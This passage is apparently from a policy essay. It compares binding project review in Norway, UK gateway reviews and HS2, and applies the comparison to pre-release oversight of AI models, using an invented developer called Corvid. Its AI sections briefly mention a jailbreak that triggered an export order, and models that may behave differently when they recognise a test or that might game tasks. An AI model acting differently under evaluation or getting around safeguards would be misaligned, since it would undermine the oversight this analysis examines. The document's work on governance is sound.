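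The outside consultants' estimate is only advice, and the government can propose a different budget. But the rules require the government to document any special reasons for departing from the usual method, and the consultants have already put their estimate in writing.

### Do Norwegian projects stay within budget?

Projects under the scheme finished 4.8% below parliament's budget on average, and 74% came in under it, according to the Concept Research Programme (2025), a group at NTNU that studies the scheme. Against the lower P50 target, 94 projects averaged an overrun of 4.4%. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (Welde and Engebø, 2024) compared 111 projects with the budgets parliament had set and found results better than most in the international research.

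The forecasts are still somewhat optimistic. If they were perfect, half the projects would have come in below P50, but only 41% did. About 15% would have cost more than P85, but roughly a quarter failed to come in under budget. The second gap may arise partly because the budget is slightly lower than P85 and agencies don't always make the cuts on their lists.

These results also don't prove that the reviews made anything cheaper. If a reviewer raises an unrealistic budget for a bridge from 2 billion to 2.5 billion, that can prevent an overrun even if the bridge costs the same as it would have without the review. Parliament still benefits from knowing the likely price before it votes. The figures don't compare reviewed projects with similar ones that weren't reviewed. The Finance Ministry, which runs the scheme, also funds NTNU's *Concept Research Programme*.

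The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens before parliament votes. Suppose the bridge was estimated to cost 1.2 billion when the Cabinet chose it, and 2.5 billion by the second review. If it then costs 2.4 billion, the statistics count it as a success. An NTNU student thesis, *Bruk av Target Value Delivery i store offentlige investeringsprosjekter*, says that large increases often come between the two reviews. The current rules try to control these increases by setting a target cost early on for most projects and requiring their planners to log every important change, with the reason for it and the name of the person who decided it.

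The review of what to build may also be the weaker of the two. Concept's researchers titled a 2024 paper *Do nothing, do minimum or do something? Why public project appraisals "always" recommend large projects* (in NTNU's *Articles and papers*). Some bodies that spend heavily are also outside parts of the scheme. The state companies that build railways and major roads arrange their own version of the second review, and the regional health authorities, which build hospitals, follow separate rules.

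### Britain's traffic lights

In the United Kingdom, a department needs the Treasury's consent to spend more than a set limit. If it goes ahead without consent, the spending is irregular, and auditors can report it to Parliament.

The British government introduced gateway reviews in 2001 to catch problems before departments committed more money. A small team from outside the project, usually civil servants from elsewhere in government and consultants, spends a few days reading documents and interviewing people. A project can have up to six reviews, from the first idea to the finished service. The team gives the project a colour rating at each review. Red originally meant that the project had to fix something immediately, but it didn't require anyone to stop.

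The link between reviews and funding became stronger in 2011, when the government created the Major Projects Authority as a partnership between the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. (Its work now belongs to the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority.) Large projects had to agree a plan that scheduled their reviews before the Treasury's main approvals. Treasury officials would therefore have an outside opinion when they made their decision, but they could approve a project despite a poor rating or refuse it despite a good one.

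For years the reviews were confidential, on the theory that staff would speak more honestly in private. The government released two reviews of its identity card scheme in 2009, after a long legal fight to withhold them. In 2013 it began publishing annual ratings for most major projects.

Publishing the ratings gave MPs and journalists a list of troubled projects to ask about. It also gave departments a reason to care about the colour itself. In the 2014 list, the government gave Universal Credit, a troubled reform of welfare payments, a new rating, "reset", instead of a colour, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee suspected an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The ratings were months old when they were published. It is hard to tell whether publishing them improved the projects, because the ratings are judgements and projects join and leave the list every year.

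### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2) began as a plan for a fast railway from London to Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. The Major Projects Authority reviewed the plan two months before ministers approved it in January 2012, when the whole network was estimated to cost about £33 billion. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the right to official information, later ordered the government to release the review, but in January 2014 the transport secretary used a rare ministerial veto to keep it secret.

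The first published ratings, in 2013, put HS2 at amber/red, the second-worst of five grades, meaning that success was in doubt and the project needed urgent action. In 2017 Parliament nevertheless approved construction of the London to Birmingham section. By 2019 costs had risen so much that the new prime minister, Boris Johnson, ordered a review led by Douglas Oakervee, a former chairman of HS2. The review found that the full network might cost as much as £106 billion, though part of the increase was inflation, and recommended going ahead with some changes. Stopping would have meant writing off billions of pounds already spent. Johnson approved the project in February 2020, and the Treasury agreed a budget of up to £44.6 billion for the first section.

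In July 2023 the official rating for the first two stages fell to red, meaning that successful delivery appeared "unachievable", but work continued. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cancelled everything north of Birmingham, citing the cost and the change in travel since the pandemic. The rating may have helped him argue for the cancellation, but it didn't trigger the decision, and he kept the section already under construction. By the end of 2024 HS2 estimated that section would cost £54 billion to £66 billion, against a budget of £44.6 billion in the same prices. In 2025 its new chief executive, Mark Wild, said construction had started too soon, before the designs were stable. A review before the investment decision should catch that kind of problem, and the Treasury had the power to make the builders wait.

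### Why the results differ

| | California high-speed rail | Norway | HS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does payment stop by default? | Yes, for bond money, until the Legislature and the Director of Finance approve | Yes, until the second review is complete and parliament votes | Yes, until the Treasury consents |
| Can the project get the money after a bad review? | Yes | Yes, but the reviewers have put their own figure on the cost | Yes |
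| Is the funder separate from the promoter? | The Legislature is, but the Director of Finance works for the governor | The Finance Ministry is a separate ministry in the same government; parliament votes | The Treasury is a separate ministry in the same government |
| Does review come before political commitment? | No, voters had approved the bonds | Usually, since the first review precedes the Cabinet's choice | Only partly, and ministers soon committed themselves |

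Payment stops by default in all three places, so the default alone can't explain why their results differ. The reviewers' power can't explain it either, because no reviewer can refuse the money.

Timing probably explains more. Norway's first review reaches the Cabinet while the ferry and the bridge are both still possible, and no minister has to abandon a promise to follow it. California's group started work in 2009, after voters had approved the railway, and HS2 received its worst rating when construction was already under way. By then, a funder that follows the advice has to write off what it has spent and explain a half-built line.

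The form of the advice also affects how easy it is to follow. A red rating or a doubt about "feasibility" leaves the funder to decide what to do, and the funder can still approve the project unchanged. Norway's reviewers recommend an amount in kroner. A finance minister who wants a bridge can accept their figure and still build it, and parliament sees a more realistic price.

The effect of separating the funder from the promoter is less clear. The federal government could cut off funding for California's railway partly because it had no stake in finishing the project, while Britain's Treasury is part of the government that had promised HS2. But a funder with no stake in a project can also stop it for political reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell when that has happened.

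Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the projects weren't equally difficult. Norway's averages come mostly from projects that cost a small fraction of what HS2 does, and the cost of another road is easier to estimate than the cost of a country's first rail line of a new kind. Norway's method might have given California a more realistic budget in 2012, but it couldn't have provided the missing $56 billion.

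## Could the same arrangements bind AI developers?

Norway's reviewers influence a bridge's budget because the ministry that wants the bridge has to ask parliament for the money. AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no parliament can withhold it. A law could still give an outside finding force in other ways, which are easiest to compare by following one finding through several arrangements.

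Corvid, the invented developer, plans to launch its newest model on 15 March. It claims the risk is very low, saying the model can't seriously help an untrained person carry out a cyberattack, but it tested the model without tools and gave it one attempt at each exercise. On 1 March a reviewer tells Corvid that this evidence doesn't support its claim, which doesn't mean the model is dangerous. METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's evidence on automated research.

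### One finding, five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who must act? | By when? | What may Corvid do meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Nobody | No deadline | Launch on 15 March |
| Annual compliance audit | The auditor must report a breach of Corvid's own framework, if there is one | The next yearly audit | Launch on 15 March |
| Adequacy judgement by a licensed verifier | Corvid must answer, and the verifier must judge the answer | 15 March for Corvid, 22 March for the verifier | Launch on 15 March, unless the government issues an emergency order |
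| Comply-or-explain duty | Corvid must accept the finding or publish its reasons for rejecting it | 15 April | Launch on 15 March, unless the law requires the answer first |
| Hold point | Corvid must produce better evidence, and the authority must decide | 60 days after Corvid submits the evidence | Improve its case and wait |

The verifier's dates follow the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The comply-or-explain deadline is 45 days because the US Energy Secretary has that long to answer the nuclear weapons safety board. The 60-day figure for the hold point is invented.

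Under voluntary review, the main pressure on Corvid is publicity, if its contract lets the reviewer publish. The White House Accord would add a board committee that receives the finding. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and will "aim" to have the committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates start the process but don't determine how quickly a company must fix a problem or whether a launch must wait.

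A compliance auditor might never consider the finding, because Corvid's framework allows release if the model solves fewer than 10% of the hard exercises, and the model solved none. Corvid would have violated its framework only if it had promised tests with tools, and even then the audit might come ten months after the launch.

A licensed verifier must consider whether the evidence is good enough, but Corvid can reply that it plans to do nothing. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act wouldn't help much either, because the government would need evidence of imminent danger and has only a lack of evidence of safety.

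OpenAI proposed something close to a comply-or-explain duty in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend changes. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, but they could release the model whatever CAISI recommended. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, which would be most likely to happen when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

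A duty to explain would have more effect if Corvid had to answer before launching. It would then have two weeks to publicly defend testing a hacking model without giving it tools, and rerunning the exercises with tools might seem easier.

At a hold point, the missing evidence becomes Corvid's problem, because Corvid can't launch until it has persuaded the authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two recent proposals in Congress that would create hold points. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers use them, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. Without testing before internal use, Corvid could run the unapproved model on its own systems throughout March and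 April. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

### Is an AI model enough like a dam?

AI models change much faster than dams and reactors. EDF took almost two and a half years to win permission to restart its reactor at Hunterston, and a frontier model would have had several successors in that time. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that agencies like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. At the moment, though, AI reviewers have too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

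A delay of between two weeks and two years seems possible. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could improve security and alignment. The delay is at least six weeks, or 30 working days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days, according to the evaluators' voluntary standard. One company's choice doesn't prove that every developer could wait that long, but it suggests that a review lasting a few weeks wouldn't ruin a leading one.

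Reviewers could also start before the model is finished. The experts advising California's governor recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers in other industries already work this way. An authority that had followed Corvid's model since January would have much less to read in March.

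A model is easier to stop than a railway in one respect. Stopping HS2 would leave half-built tunnels, but Corvid can switch its model off and back on within days, as long as the model runs only on servers Corvid controls. If Corvid publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), nobody can reliably withdraw it.

The quality of the evidence is a harder problem. Engineers at Hunterston could inspect the graphite and count the cracks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems get more complex. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

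Tests can still be informative. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Corvid's argument fails if its model solves eight of the ten hard exercises once it has tools, but even if the model solves none, some doubt remains about whether it lacks the ability.

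AI also has no agreed level of acceptable risk. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes numerical targets, and it generally doesn't press for further improvements once the chance of an accident killing any particular person near a site is below one in a million per year. Proposals for AI use different kinds of tests. The FRONTIER Act would weigh risks against benefits. Anthropic's draft bill, according to Baker Botts, would let the government block a model only if a disaster causing more than $1 billion in losses, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, was foreseeable in the near term. OpenAI's proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

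Definitions like these can take years to settle. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies have to report. Without a clear threshold, an authority could refuse Corvid's model in March and approve a competitor's riskier one in April.

The shortage of reviewers is partly due to a lack of money. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks experts' salaries would be a bigger constraint than computing, because AI companies compete for the same people.

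### What could replace control of the money?

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who hadn't been part of the earlier safety evaluations. This is the clearest public case of an outside finding halting the use of a frontier model, although the finding came from testing a released model rather than reviewing a safety case.

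Sexton considers the order a bad precedent. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or describing what had made the model safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton says has similar capabilities, faced no such order.

**Government purchasing** rules would put milder pressure on developers. Agencies could refuse to buy a model until a reviewer had cleared it, as American agencies require security assessments of cloud services under the FedRAMP programme. OpenAI's proposal includes a purchasing condition, though Khan says it depends on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Losing government business also may not stop a company with many other customers from releasing a model. Sexton cites a report that the Pentagon was still blacklisting Anthropic in May 2026, after their relationship broke down, and Anthropic had Fable 5 on the market the following month.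 Private buyers could also apply pressure. Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses, recommends checking contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

**Access to computing power** could be a stronger lever, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and few companies make them. A government could allow chip makers and cloud companies to supply only developers that had passed a review. The nearest evidence, from American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, isn't entirely encouraging. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December over chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer, which he said he hadn't known about. Large data centres at home would be easier to monitor. But by 1 March Corvid has already trained its model, and if the company owns enough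 chips to run the model, cutting off new supplies won't stop the launch.

**Insurance** influences nuclear operators because the law requires them to buy it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared pool if any reactor has a very costly accident. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, because private insurers weren't willing to cover the worst case. If Corvid needed insurance to launch, an insurer that read the reviewer's finding could demand better tests or a higher premium. But without a legal duty to insure, Corvid could launch uninsured.

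**Protection from liability** can persuade companies to volunteer for review. Since 2002, American companies have been able to submit anti-terrorism products to the Department of Homeland Security, which can limit their liability for a terrorist attack if it approves the product. Hundreds have applied. But if the reviewers make a mistake, the victims may get less compensation.

If Corvid earned this protection just by having a review, it would look for a lenient reviewer. If it had to resolve the reviewer's findings first, it would go without the protection until it resolved the finding of 1 March. The protection is valuable only if Corvid faces a real threat of liability, and the rules on liability are unsettled. OpenAI's proposal rejects blanket protection, but Khan notes that it doesn't say how careful a company has to be, or whether following the rules would be a complete defence. *Senate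 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something closer to a nuclear site licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which AI companies would need a public charter to operate, renewable every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. A charter would give the government power over a company that takes no public money. But closing a company over one weak safety case is so drastic that officials might never do it, so the approval for each system would probably matter more.

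### Who should be able to say no?

Third Way wants a mandatory review before every frontier release and a ban on selling models that fail it. Sexton would make any block on a model temporary and reversible where possible, and would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. For example, the authority might let Corvid supply its model to power companies in April while it reran its exercises before a wider release.

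A president could use this power against a company he dislikes. Sexton takes this danger seriously but argues that the White House already decides which models reach the market, as the Fable 5 order showed. A statute that set clear criteria and required a public explanation for each decision would make abuse harder to hide but wouldn't prevent it.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers hope they would make these decisions with less political influence and keep up better with the industry. Sexton recognises both advantages, but notes that verifiers would depend on developers for their fees and have more trouble getting classified information. Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. Governments usually accredit private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, and Khan counts only about five frontier developers. As companies produce more versions and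 use more models internally, using both public and private reviewers might make sense.

Supporters of voluntary review worry most about delay. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, compares binding review to bridge inspection in a city where only three firms qualify, every appointment takes nine months and engineers never learn why their designs failed. A company with $5 billion in revenue can wait, but a laboratory of 12 engineers might lose its investors before it won an appeal. The newsletter acknowledges that some review may be justified and that the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers only for the very largest developers. It calls for published waiting times, written reasons for refusals and a way to take evidence from one reviewer to another. These changes would help small companies, although Khan warns that a growing company would still face a sudden cost when it crossed the threshold.

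The strongest objection to voluntary review is that a company can withdraw when it expects unfavourable findings. Waiting may also make review harder. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets more difficult as models become more powerful.

Anthropic's position has shifted. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that failed tests, according to Khan. Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would have made the government persuade a judge first. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. The company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario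 Amodei, proposed that authorities be able, under clear procedures, to stop the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

### Should immature tests carry a veto?

OpenAI's proposal would deny evaluators a veto, and the state of the tests is a good reason for caution about granting one. A test that predicts real use badly will sometimes block a harmless model, which delays its benefits and may help a less careful competitor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 tries to reduce the dilemma by making companies disclose their safety practices and letting government check their claims, so that later rules can be based on better evidence.

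But weak tests undermine Corvid's claim as much as the reviewer's doubts. If nobody knows what the exercises imply about real attacks, Corvid doesn't know that the risk is very low. Somebody still has to decide what happens on 15 March, and the real disagreement is over whether Corvid or the public should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. For most products, the public can reasonably bear them because courts can award compensation afterwards. Khan thinks OpenAI's approach is workable for most purposes but weakest for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo.

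Opponents of a veto can reply that if the authority demands proof nobody can produce, every model will fail and the hold point will become a ban. Some people want a ban, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have proposed outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An authority that doesn't want a ban has to say in advance what evidence will be enough. For Corvid, that could mean letting an outside team rerun the hard exercises with tools and fifty attempts each, then allowing a limited release if the model still fails them. This wouldn't prove the model safe, but it would answer the reviewer's specific doubt, and Corvid could do it in weeks.

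### Could binding review make things worse?

Official approval could make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Customers may notice only that the model was approved, and Corvid's staff may stop looking for problems after approval. An authority can limit the damage by making its approval narrow and temporary, and by continuing to check the model after release. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the safety rules, which would give Corvid less reason to relax once its model is approved.

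Developers could also gain too much influence over the authority. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the industry, partly from measurements that developers supply, and CAISI would have to recruit from the same companies. Khan doesn't think CAISI can exclude industry, because most of the expertise is there, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say. Staff would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Advisory reviews have this problem too, but industry influence over a hold point is more dangerous because the result is official permission.

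Each additional reviewer could leak a training method or a way around a safeguard. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic. Redactions can badly weaken a voluntary finding, but binding review may need less public disclosure because an authority with the power to refuse can read everything in private and act on it. The authority would still have to publish its reasons so that outsiders could tell a careful refusal from another Fable 5 order.
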